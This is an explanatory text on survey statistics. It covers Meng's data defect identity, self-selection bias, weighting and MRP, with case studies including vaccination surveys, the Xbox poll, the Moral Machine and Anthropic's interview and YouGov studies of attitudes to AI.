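Meng (2018) derived an identity that separates the effect of who answers from the effect of how many answer, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Suppose a country has $N$ adults, and $n$ of them answer a yes-or-no question. For each adult, let $Y$ be 1 if that person would say yes and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the person answers and 0 otherwise. A bar denotes the average over all $N$ adults, so $\bar{Y}$ is the true share who would say yes and $\bar{R} = n/N$ is the fraction who answer.

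Among the people who answer, the share saying yes is $\overline{RY}/\bar{R}$. Subtracting the true share gives

$$\text{error} = \frac{\overline{RY}}{\bar{R}} - \bar{Y} = \frac{\overline{RY} - \bar{R}\,\bar{Y}}{\bar{R}}.$$

The numerator is the covariance of $R$ and $Y$, which equals their correlation $\rho$ multiplied by their two standard deviations. Because $R$ is either 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\bar{R}(1-\bar{R})}$. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of $Y$. Then

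$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{R}}{\bar{R}}} \times \sigma = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

The first factor, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly answering is correlated with the opinion. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the opinion makes no difference. The second factor depends on how much of the population does not answer, and falls to zero only when everyone answers. The third, $\sigma$, measures how divided the population is. If all adults agreed, it would be zero and one reply would be enough.

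The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of replies, however they were collected. It assumes that people's recorded answers match their real answers, so it leaves out errors from confusing questions or dishonest replies.

### One hundred thousand answers to the invented question

Suppose a company puts the invented question about political opinions on an open form in a country of 260 million adults, and 100,000 of them answer. Regular AI users are more likely to see the form and to care about it, so they make up 90% of respondents, although they are only 30% of adults. Within each group, the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't. The share saying yes is

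$$0.90 \times 0.54 + 0.10 \times 0.34 = 0.486 + 0.034 = 0.52.$$

The true share is 40%, but the form shows a majority of 52%. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.3 points. A company that reported "52%, plus or minus 0.3" would be wrong by 12 points.

Solving the identity for the correlation gives

$$\rho = \frac{0.12}{\sqrt{259{,}900{,}000/100{,}000} \times \sqrt{0.40 \times 0.60}} \approx \frac{0.12}{51.0 \times 0.49} \approx 0.005.$$

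In most research, a correlation of 0.005 would be considered negligible. Here it means that about 5.0 in every 10,000 adults who would say yes answered the form, compared with 3.1 in every 10,000 who would say no. That gap of about two people in 10,000 is enough to change the result because so few people answered. Low response also limits how large the correlation can get. If every reply had come from someone who would say yes, the form would have shown 100% support, but the correlation would still have been only 0.024.

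The effective sample size shows the damage more clearly. In the previous section it allowed for uneven weights, but it can also allow for bias. A simple random sample of $m$ people has an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/m$. Setting this equal to the squared error of the open call gives

$$m = \frac{\sigma^2}{\text{error}^2} = \frac{0.24}{0.12^2} \approx 17.$$

The 100,000 answers are as accurate as a random sample of 17 people. Even this comparison is too favorable to the open call, because some random samples of 17 would give figures that were too high and others too low, and the average of many such samples would approach 40%. Repeating the open call would give 52% every time. By the same arithmetic, the *Literary Digest*'s 2.3 million ballots for the two main candidates were as accurate as a random sample of about six voters.

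### Population size and the margin of error

The previous section noted that a random sample of 1,000 is almost as precise for the US as for Luxembourg. This stops being true once people select themselves. The standard error of a simple random sample, including a small correction for finite populations, is $\sigma\sqrt{(N-n)/(n(N-1))}$. Dividing the identity by it cancels everything except

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{standard error}} = \rho\sqrt{N-1}.$$

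At a fixed correlation, the error grows with the square root of the population, relative to the margin pollsters normally report. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. Random selection avoids this because the correlation in a random draw arises by chance and is typically around $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or 0.00006 for 260 million adults, which cancels the growth with population size. In an open call, the correlation depends on people's habits and interests, which don't weaken as a country gets bigger.

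In a country of 2.6 million adults who behave just like those in the example, 1,000 people would answer the form, 90% of them would be regular users, and the result would again be 52%. The error is 12 points in both countries, but the margin of error is 3.1 points in the smaller country and 0.3 in the larger. The error is therefore about 8 standard errors in the smaller country and 77 in the larger. Meng's warning that "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" applies here, because the larger country's tiny margin makes an equally wrong result much more misleading.

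Publicising the form until a million people had answered would not help either, if nine in ten of them were still regular users. The result would still be 52% and the effective sample size would still be 17, but the margin of error would shrink to 0.1 points. The correlation would rise to about 0.015, because it can change as more people reply.

When a sample is biased, a small one offers some protection because its wide margin of error can still include the true value. With the 3-point bias in the earlier nonresponse example, 1,000 respondents and a margin of about 3 points, the reported range would contain the true value about half the time. With 100,000 respondents and the same bias, the range would almost never contain it.

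A sample of 99% of a population has almost no error, even if its selection is somewhat biased. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, traces people's faith in big data partly to this fact. But Meng shows that accuracy improves slowly as a sample grows towards that size. With a correlation of 0.05 between whether people respond and what they answer, responses from half of all eligible American voters in 2016, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

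A non-random sample compares better with a random survey when it covers most of the population. Meng compares records that cover 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% that has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their correlation between being included and giving a particular answer is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half of the population, the threshold falls to 13. A company could make use of high coverage when its target population is small. If 400 of its 500 business customers answer an open form and 52% of them say yes, the share among all 500 must lie between 41.6% and 61.6%, whatever the other 100 think. With 100,000 answers from 260 million adults, the same calculation leaves almost any share possible.

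The company cannot calculate the correlation from its replies alone, because everyone in its data answered. It also needs to know the true share, or have good evidence about it from elsewhere. Election results provide the true share for a vote, but no election will show what share of adults want an opinionated assistant. Meng used a large online survey about the 2016 US election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 for people who planned to vote for Donald Trump. Most of the survey's respondents came from opt-in panels. He then supposed that all the late polls combined had reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. At that correlation, their answers would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, with a margin of error of 5 points instead of the 0.06 points for a random sample of 2.3 million. This illustrates the scale of the problem but doesn't measure how bad the polls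 were, since the 1% was a guess and he used the survey's answers before weighting.

### Three surveys of vaccination

COVID-19 vaccination gave statisticians a rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. It checked them against figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which compiled counts of the doses each state had administered.

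| | Axios–Ipsos | Census Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of answers | 1,000 per wave | 75,000 every two weeks | 250,000 a week |
| Whom the survey could invite | Members of a panel recruited by post from random addresses | Households whose email address or mobile number the Census Bureau had | Active Facebook users |
| Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | 4.2 points | 14 points | 17 points |
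| Overestimate if the CDC count was off by up to 5% | 1 to 7 points | 11 to 17 points | 14 to 20 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% ranges contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 waves, while the Household Pulse Survey's ranges almost never did. The Delphi–Facebook survey's ranges were too narrow to see on a graph, yet in April its 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

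Both large surveys invited people at random rather than through an open call. Facebook showed invitations to a random sample of its active users each day, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from the 81% of its address file for which it had an email address or mobile number. The Bureau invited about a million people per wave, so 75,000 answers imply a response rate of around 7.5%. Random invitations could not make up for the absence of people the surveys had no way to invite or people who ignored the invitation.

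They can still reduce the error because, as Bradley and colleagues explain, the population size that matters is the size of the pool at the stage where selection first becomes biased. If the only problem is that some of the million invited people don't reply, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of a million, which is 1,000. If the people without listed contact details already differ from everyone else, the pool is all 255 million adults and the multiplier is about 16,000. For Axios–Ipsos it could be as low as 45, because Ipsos invited only about 2,000 panel members to get 1,000 answers. That figure favors Ipsos because it leaves out people who declined to join the panel.

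The invented figures show the same advantage. In the earlier nonresponse example, 20% of a random sample replied and the result was 3 points too high. The correlation was about 0.03, six times that of the open call, but the error was only a quarter of the open call's. When a company invites 5,000 people at random and 1,000 reply, only 4,000 are missing, compared with almost 260 million in the open call.

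The exact causes of the errors in the vaccination surveys are less clear. Even after weighting, the Delphi–Facebook sample had nearly 20 points too few adults without a college degree, and in all three surveys these adults were less likely to say they had been vaccinated. Delphi–Facebook's organisers did not weight by education or race, but the Census Bureau did, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Political affiliation and rural living may explain some of the remaining error. Differences in weighting alone cannot explain the gap between the surveys. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as Delphi–Facebook largely did, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook at the time.

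The comparison also does not establish that small surveys are generally more accurate. Axios–Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. This difference in wording may have raised or lowered its estimate. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the benchmark.

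An open call can mislead a company about changes over time as well as about overall percentages. The organisers of the Delphi–Facebook survey urged caution with its overall percentages but recommended it for tracking changes and comparing groups. Yet both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors grew from a few points in January to the figures in the table. This could happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changed. Whether someone was vaccinated depended on eligibility early on and more on personal choice later, and people who chose vaccination may also have been more likely to answer surveys.

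The rankings of states were also unreliable at first. The Delphi–Facebook ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's in March, but 0.78 by May. Comparisons can therefore be useful when the true differences are large, but an organiser without a benchmark would not know which month's ranking was more reliable.

### When self-selection does little harm

If the decision to answer is unrelated to the opinion, the correlation is close to zero and an open call can give an accurate percentage. Suppose the company's form also asks whether the assistant should put a short answer before a long explanation, and that 70% of regular users and 70% of other adults would say yes. Nine in ten respondents are regular users, but the result will still be 70% if the respondents from each group are typical of that group on this question. The same 100,000 people would then give an accurate result about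 short answers even though their replies were misleading about political opinions. As Meng emphasises, data quality always depends on the question, so it makes little sense to call a whole set of replies good or bad.

It is hard to show that people's decision to respond is unrelated to their opinions. Bradley and colleagues argue that a bias on one question means the whole sample is unrepresentative, so researchers need some other reason to trust the remaining results. A good record is weak evidence, because the *Literary Digest* had one before its wrong forecast in 1936, and its editors protested afterwards that they had used the same method as before. Weighting the replies may remove only part of the bias.

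Self-selection also matters much less when the company wants to learn what views people hold, not how common each view is. In the invented open call, people who don't regularly use AI made up seven-tenths of the population but only a tenth of the replies, so the percentages are unreliable. Even so, 10,000 of them answered, ten times as many people as a typical national poll interviews in total, and any of them could raise a point that the company had missed.

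The *Digest*'s editors made a similar defence. They called their poll a public service for those who cared to take part and said, "We did not attempt to interpret the figures." Presenting the 2.4 million postcards that way would have been reasonable, but the magazine also used them to forecast that Landon would win 370 electoral votes.

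## Correcting a voluntary response with quotas, weights and models

A company with 100,000 replies to its form, nine in ten from regular AI users, can try to correct its lopsided sample. It can limit how many people of each kind may answer, count some answers more than others, or estimate each group's opinion with a statistical model. All three methods assume that, within each group the company distinguishes, the people who answered have the same opinions, on average, as the people who did not.

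### Quotas

A quota is a target for the number of respondents from one group. In the invented country, 30% of adults use AI regularly. A company that wants 1,000 answers would therefore accept 300 regular users and 700 other adults, and turn away anyone who arrived after their group was full. If the respondents in each group are typical of it, 162 of the users and 238 of the others say yes. That makes 400 out of 1,000, the correct 40%.

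Survey firms often fill quotas from opt-in panels. According to OPRE (2024), a US government research office, the firms recruit members with offers suggesting that people can earn money or rewards by taking part. Recruits then give information about themselves, which the firm may use to select them for particular surveys. A firm with a large panel can fill quotas for age, sex and region within days.

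Quotas control how many people come from each group, but not which people. The first 700 non-users who click on a link about AI are probably more interested in AI than the average non-user, even though they fill the company's quota exactly.

### Weighting by group

Post-stratification does the same job after the answers are in. The company divides the population into groups, called cells, and uses the replies to estimate the share of each cell that would say yes. It then averages the estimates according to the cells' sizes in the population, not in the sample. If cell $j$ contains $N_j$ adults and its estimated share is $\hat{y}_j$, the result is

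$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The invented open call has two cells. Regular users sent 90,000 replies, 54% of them yes, and other adults sent 10,000, 34% of them yes. Post-stratification weights each cell by its share of the population, which gives $0.30 \times 54 + 0.70 \times 34 = 40\%$ yes, compared with 52% in the raw replies.

The company would get the same answer by weighting each respondent by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each regular user then counts as $0.30/0.90 = 0.33$ of a person, and each other respondent counts as $0.70/0.10 = 7$ people.

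The correction reduces precision because most of the result now depends on the 10,000 people with large weights. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $0.90 \times 0.33^2 + 0.10 \times 7^2 \approx 5$, so the design effect is 5. The effective sample size falls from 100,000 to 20,000, and the margin of error grows from 0.3 to 0.7 points, an increase much smaller than the 12-point error that the correction removes.

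To calculate the weights, the company must know that 30% of adults are regular users. It needs a good random survey that defines "regular user" the same way, because its own form cannot provide this figure and a census is unlikely to include it. If the survey estimate were wrong, at 40%, the weighted result would be 42%. A company that commissions such a survey could add the question about political opinions to it, which would cost another $1,000 at NORC's prices. Weighting the open call makes more sense when someone else has already published the population share, or when the company wants to compare groups too small for a random sample of 1,000.

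### What the weights cannot correct

Now suppose the people who answered were keener on an opinionated assistant than others in their own group. Among regular users, 60% of respondents say yes but the true share is 54%, and among other adults, 40% say yes but the true share is 34%. Weighting by AI use gives $0.30 \times 60 + 0.70 \times 40 = 46\%$.

| | Respondents typical of their group | Respondents 6 points keener than their group |
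|---|---|---|
| True share of all adults | 40% | 40% |
| Raw result | 52% | 58% |
| Result weighted by AI use | 40% | 46% |
| Margin of error after weighting | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Equivalent random sample after weighting | 20,000 | 67 |

Weighting removed 12 of the 18 points of error in the second case. With the remaining 6 points, the 100,000 replies are still only as accurate as a random sample of $0.24/0.06^2 \approx 67$ people. In terms of Meng's identity, weighting by AI use removed the part of the correlation between groups and left the part within them. The company couldn't detect this from the replies, because its calculations, including the margin of error, would look the same in both cases.

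The company might do much worse if it never asked about AI use. Many pollsters weight on age and sex because official figures for both are easy to find. Suppose that half of the country's adults are under 45, and that 40% of them use AI regularly, compared with 20% of older adults. Suppose also that whether people answer, and what they say, depends only on whether they use AI. Then 64% of the respondents are under 45, and weighting them down to 50% changes the result only from 52% to 51.7%. The age profile now matches the country's, but regular users still make up 93% of the younger respondents and 84% of the older ones. Weighting on sex as well would help only if men and women used AI at very different rates, and even then not by much.

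### Estimating thousands of small groups

The obvious remedy is to use more characteristics, since people of the same age, sex, education and level of AI use probably resemble one another more than people who share only an age. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells, and many soon contain no respondents. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) addresses this by using data from similar cells to help estimate each cell.

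Researchers first fit a model that predicts each person's answer from the characteristics that define the cells. For the invented question, it might be

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha + a_{\text{age}} + a_{\text{sex}} + a_{\text{region}} + a_{\text{AI use}}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a starting point shared by everyone, each $a$ is an adjustment for a category the person belongs to, and $\text{logit}^{-1}$ converts any number to a probability. The model is multilevel because it treats the adjustments for each set of categories, such as regions, as draws from one bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the curve's width from the data. A region's adjustment depends mostly on its own respondents' answers if there are many of them, but if there are only a few, the model pulls the adjustment towards zero, which moves the region's estimate closer to what people elsewhere said.

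A simplified calculation shows roughly how strong the pull is. Suppose all three respondents in a cell say yes, and the model predicts that 40% of people like them would. If cells typically differ from the model's prediction by 10 percentage points, the three answers get a weight of $3/(3 + 0.24/0.10^2) = 1/9$, and the estimate is about 47% instead of 100%. With 300 respondents, the cell's own answers would get a weight of 93%.

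Once the model has an estimate for every cell, including the empty ones, the researchers average the estimates, weighting each by its cell's population, as in ordinary post-stratification. MRP therefore requires the number of people in each cell, which is often harder to find than the total for each characteristic. It also still assumes that respondents in a cell are similar to the people in that cell who didn't respond. The model makes it possible to use finer cells, which make this assumption more plausible, but people who fill in forms about chatbots may still differ from people of the same age, sex and habits who don't.

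### The Xbox poll

The best-known success for this method used a sample at least as unrepresentative as the one in the invented open call. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, analysed a poll that anyone on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform could answer during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The poll collected 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

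The researchers sorted respondents by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in the 2008 election. This produced 176,256 cells with about two people in each, too few for simple averages within cells to be useful. After MRP, the estimate of Obama's share made the day before the election was 0.6 points from the result. The estimates for the 50 states and the District of Columbia are a stronger test, because a single national figure could be close by luck. They were off by 2.5 points on average. Even for women aged 65 and over, a rare group on a gaming platform, the estimate for Obama was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

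The method worked so well largely because the researchers knew how people had voted four years earlier. Most people who vote for a party's candidate in one election do so again in the next, so once the cells separated Obama's former voters from his opponent's, respondents could differ much less from others in their cell. The researchers also knew how many people belonged in each cell. They used 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters for this, because the government's Current Population Survey does not record party.

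In another analysis of the Xbox data, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted for party affiliation as well as demographics and concluded that opinion had moved little during the campaign. Much of the apparent movement came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates from day to day. An analyst who adjusted only for demographics could have mistaken these changes in who answered for changes in opinion.

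No comparable variable exists for the question of whether an assistant should give political opinions. Nobody has voted on it, so respondents cannot report a past vote and no exit poll can supply the cell sizes. Party and AI use might each predict part of the answer, but AI use accounts for every difference between respondents and nonrespondents only in an invented example.

Some evidence from outside the 2012 election is encouraging. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, applied a similar method to the 2016 election and reported that a single poll did at least as well as averages of traditional polls. Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, in *Non-Representative Surveys*, tried an open online poll on social and political attitudes and described such surveys in their subtitle as "Fast, Cheap, and Mostly Accurate". Rothschild worked on all of these studies,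 so they are not independent tests. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, found that non-random samples had often done well in electoral polling but that the evidence was less clear in other fields.

### Opt-in panels against known figures

Researchers usually test a panel by asking its members about things that government statistics already record. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports one such test. In the summer of 2021, researchers asked about 5,000 adults from each of six sources the same questions. Three sources were panels recruited from random postal addresses, and three were opt-in samples with quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. The researchers weighted all six the same way and compared the results with 28 benchmarks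 on subjects such as voting, health, work and family life.

| Average error, in percentage points | Panels recruited at random | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 28 benchmarks | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Adults aged 18 to 29, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Hispanic adults, 25 benchmarks | 3.6 | 10.8 |

The individual opt-in samples had average errors of 5.0 to 6.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the worst random panel. Chance explains little of the difference, since a random sample of 5,000 has a margin of error of about 1.4 points before any design effect. Weighting could not have removed all of the opt-in error, because Pew Research Center attributes much of it to people who did not answer truthfully.

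All three random panels overestimated one benchmark, turnout in the 2020 election, by 8 or 9 points, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point. This is probably because panel members are more civically engaged than the public, which weighting on volunteering and voter registration did not fully correct.

Most benchmarks concern facts about the respondents' own lives. Attitudes to AI have no official count, so researchers can only compare one sample with another. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) did this for the Sentience Institute in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In November and December 2024, they gave the same questionnaire to 1,099 American adults recruited through the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a platform that many academics use. They chose Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which fills quotas for characteristics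 such as age and sex.

After weighting, the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Ipsos sample, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% in the Prolific sample. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, more educated and much more familiar with AI: 64% of them had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

Weighting on experience with AI, as in the invented open call, would probably do little to close the gap. Pauketat and colleagues tested how much of the gap they could explain by differences in age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI. They used six combined measures of attitudes, including moral concern for AI and perceived threat from it. These differences explained 4.3% of the gap in moral concern and at most 7.6% of the gap in any measure. On four of the six measures, adjusting for them would have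 widened the gap. People of similar age, politics and experience with AI apparently gave different answers depending on where the researchers had found them. Weighting cannot correct for this, and the questions were close to those an AI company would ask.

The study does not establish which sample was closer to the public, although its title implies that Ipsos is the standard. The Ipsos respondents came from iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other panels, and NORC's *RANDS COVID-19 Survey 1* (2020) describes Dynata's sample as a "nonprobability online opt-in sample". The study therefore seems to compare two sets of volunteers. The Ipsos sample matched the census on more characteristics, including income, which is a reason to prefer it but does not prove that its 66% is right.

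### The dispute over margins of error

The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 points for each of the two figures for the ban. The range would be 63% to 69% for Ipsos and 54% to 60% for Prolific. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one misses the true figure. Pollsters disagree about whether to publish such margins for volunteer samples.

The case against is that the formula measures how much results would vary if researchers repeated a random draw, and volunteers are not drawn at random. AAPOR, the main professional body for American pollsters, dropped its opposition to such figures in 2015, on condition that pollsters explain the model behind them. Its guidance (AAPOR 2016) accepts several methods. One is the ordinary formula, with the result enlarged for the design effect, which gives the 0.7 points in the invented example. Another is the bootstrap, in which a computer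 draws hundreds of new samples from the replies and records how much the result varies among them. But every new sample consists of people who answered, so if respondents are 6 points too keen, the new samples will be about 6 points too keen as well, and the bootstrap will give a narrow range around 46%.

The guidance acknowledges this in its suggested wording, which states that the margin assumes the weighted estimates are approximately unbiased. One of the endings it offers adds that nobody has done an analysis to validate that assumption. A pollster could therefore follow the guidance by printing a margin of 0.7 points and adding that no one has checked the assumption behind it. Few newspaper readers would guess that the unchecked assumption could make the margin worthless.

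AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) still allows pollsters to give a measure of precision for a non-random sample if they define it and describe in detail how they specified the model, validated its assumptions and calculated the measure. Otherwise they must say that the sample was not random, that they provide no such measure, and how this may affect what readers can infer. The Code also forbids claims of precision that the sampling method does not warrant.

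Defenders of margins of error for opt-in samples point out that random samples no longer meet the textbook conditions either. When about three in every hundred people approached end up in a panel's results, the pollster is also assuming that the people who stayed resemble the people who left. AAPOR recommends stating and testing that assumption for both kinds of sample. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, go further, arguing that random selection is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey. Enns, Goranson and colleagues had earlier put Pew's benchmark questions to Verasight's panel and reported that the panel was more accurate than all three of Pew's opt-in samples. APPAM's *Better Surveys Better Data* (2026) replies that an occasional success does not predict accuracy across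 questions and populations.

The benchmark results favour random sampling, but they also show that the margins of error pollsters usually report for it can be misleading. The random panels' average error of 2.6 points was much better than the opt-in samples' 5.8, but it was still more than chance should produce in samples of 5,000. For turnout, a conventional margin would have been misleading in all three random panels. NORC (2025), which combines random and opt-in respondents in some of its surveys, notes that statisticians have no agreed method for calculating the variance of non-random samples.

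Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose reporting a total margin of error for every poll, whatever its sampling method. They would take the square root of the largest mean squared error that could plausibly arise, counting bias as well as chance. Suppose that the company in the example is willing to assume that respondents differ from others in their group by no more than 6 points. The standard error after weighting is 0.35 points, so the total is

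$$\sqrt{6^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 6.0 \text{ points}.$$

Almost all of this comes from the assumption, and collecting more replies would not reduce it. Critics could call the choice of 6 points arbitrary, so someone has to defend it. But a margin of 0.7 points also requires an assumption, that the difference is zero, which is harder to defend.

### Forty million decisions by volunteers

The Moral Machine is the best-known attempt to learn how machines should behave by asking anyone who cares to answer. Visitors to the website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whom it should kill. For example, they might choose between killing three elderly people on a crossing and killing a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

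The researchers wanted many responses because they were studying nine factors at once, including the characters' age, sex, social status, number and whether they were crossing legally. The site varied the factors at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each one changed a character's chance of being spared. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Visitors also strongly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

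The standard error of the figure for age was 0.08 points, and the researchers left confidence intervals off their chart because the intervals were too narrow to matter. That precision applies only to estimates about the site's visitors, who had chosen to play an online game about car crashes. Awad and colleagues suggest that these visitors resembled the "internet-connected, tech-savvy population" interested in driverless cars.

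The researchers post-stratified their data as a check, and they count the result among several good signs that the data are reliable. Countries also fell into groups that matched earlier research on culture, and the more culturally distant a country was from the United States on an established measure, the more its visitors' choices differed from Americans' (a correlation of 0.49). These findings are reasons to trust broad comparisons between countries, but they are weaker evidence about the percentages within a country, because people who enjoy such games could differ from their compatriots in much the same way everywhere. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to take the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

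The most serious challenge concerned the answers on offer more than who answered. Visitors had to choose one group or the other, and could not say that the car should ignore a person's sex or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the US and the UK simpler questions about one factor at a time. Of the half randomly assigned to pick a side, 87.7% would save women rather than men. The other half could also answer that the car should treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

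Bigman and Gray recruited 1,129 Prolific members with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity and, when they forced them to choose, found much the same preferences as the Moral Machine had. The Prolific members were also volunteers, so both groups could share a bias despite the agreement. Still, the agreement suggests that replacing the website's visitors with a better-balanced sample would have changed the results less than adding a third answer did. A forced choice can also exaggerate a preference, as the 87.7% shows, because someone who is almost indifferent between saving men and women adds as much to the percentage as someone who feels strongly.

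In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine's researchers objected that the third answer had an unfair advantage because its wording referred only to treating lives equally, while the other two used the word "kill" for what the car should do. When Bigman and Gray tried a less attractive wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. It remained high for sex, at 92.6%.

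The researchers also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had set a slider for each factor after playing. Visitors could choose the middle to treat both sides equally. The middle was the most common choice for sex and fitness, but most visitors still favoured the young. The sliders often started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents had wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, so the disagreement over age remains unresolved. On sex, both methods suggest that most people who lean one way when forced to choose don't want a car to act on that preference.

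The invented question has the same weakness. Respondents can only say yes or no to an assistant that gives its own political opinion, and cannot choose one that sets out both sides instead. Many of the 54% of regular users who said yes might have preferred that option, and so might many of the non-users who said no. The company can weight its 100,000 replies by AI use, age and party, but weighting cannot estimate support for an option that the question didn't include.

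## One company's two studies: 80,508 volunteers and 51,993 panel members

In the last two months of 2025, Anthropic asked people about AI in two ways. It invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, in effect an open call limited to its own users. It also had the polling firm YouGov give a questionnaire to Americans from an opt-in panel, using quotas and weights. The answers look very different, but much of the difference probably comes from how Anthropic asked. Comparing groups within the panel survey gives better evidence about self-selection.

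### Interviews run by Claude

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages, held during one week in December. Claude conducted them through a tool called Anthropic Interviewer. According to Anthropic, researchers define a study's goals, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers settle the final list. Claude then interviews each participant in their own language and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. Afterwards it identifies themes and selects quotations, and researchers check the findings. Anthropic tested the tool on 1,250 professionals and released those interviews for others to study.

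In the interview, Claude asked four main questions. According to a commentary, *What do you want from AI?*, the first was what the participant had last used AI for. The others were what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to it or to their values. Claude's follow-up questions affected the results. Many people began by talking about productivity but, when Claude asked what that would make possible, said they wanted more time with their families. Without the follow-ups, the interviews would have recorded more hopes about work.

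Claude also turned the conversations into percentages. It assigned each person one main hope and every concern they raised, an average of 2.3 per person.

The article does not report how many account holders saw the invitation, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. Suppose there were 10 million account holders (an invented number) and the correlation between taking part and holding some opinion was 0.005, the size Meng estimated for an election survey. By his identity, the 80,508 interviews would then be about as accurate as a random sample of 325 account holders.

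Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found AI valuable enough to keep using it. They all had personal accounts, and The Decoder's *Claude survey* points out that this excludes enterprise users. Among participants who described how AI had made them more productive, 48% mentioned being able to do new things and 40% mentioned speed. People whose employers gave them Claude to finish existing work faster might have mentioned speed more often than new things.

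The study's title refers only to what 81,000 people want, but the text sometimes makes broader claims. For example, "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively" is true of the participants, but the study gives no basis for applying it to anyone else.

### A questionnaire for YouGov's panel

Anthropic (2026) calls its panel survey the Anthropic Public Record and plans to repeat it regularly. Between 1 November and 11 December, YouGov collected 51,993 responses from US residents aged 16 and over. It drew a separate sample for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, with quotas in each for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. The target was about 1,000 people in most places and 500 in six of the smaller ones, though Alaska supplied only 232. The survey was so large because Anthropic wanted figures for every state, and the last 50,000 responses would have added little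 to a national percentage alone.

Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. They also marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted anyone above the bottom of the scale as worried. Other questions covered AI's ability to do 14 workplace tasks, the government's role in eight areas, and trust in institutions.

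### Setting the answers side by side

| | Volunteers interviewed by Claude | Members of YouGov's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Most common hopes | Professional excellence 18.8%, personal transformation 13.7%, life management 13.5% | Curing diseases 48%, helping people with disabilities 36%, technological progress and an easier life 23% each |
| How the study recorded hopes | One per person, coded from free answers | Top three from a list of 17 |
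| Most common worries | Unreliability 26.7%, jobs and the economy 22.3%, loss of human autonomy 21.9% | Job loss 64%, cognitive dependency 56%, misinformation 52% |
| How the study recorded worries | Any number, coded from free answers | A rating for each of 20 harms |

Panel members seem almost three times as likely as volunteers to worry about jobs. They also seem 3.4 times as likely to worry that people will stop thinking for themselves (56% against 16.3%) and 3.8 times as likely to worry about misinformation (52% against 13.6%). Almost any worry will score higher when people see it on a list and need only be "somewhat worried" to count. In conversation, most people mention two or three things and stop. If the volunteers were unusually relaxed about jobs in particular, the ratio for jobs should be the largest of the three, but it is the smallest. The volunteers' jobs category also includes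 inequality and stagnant wages, so it does not exactly match the panel's. Even so, question format could account for most of the gap.

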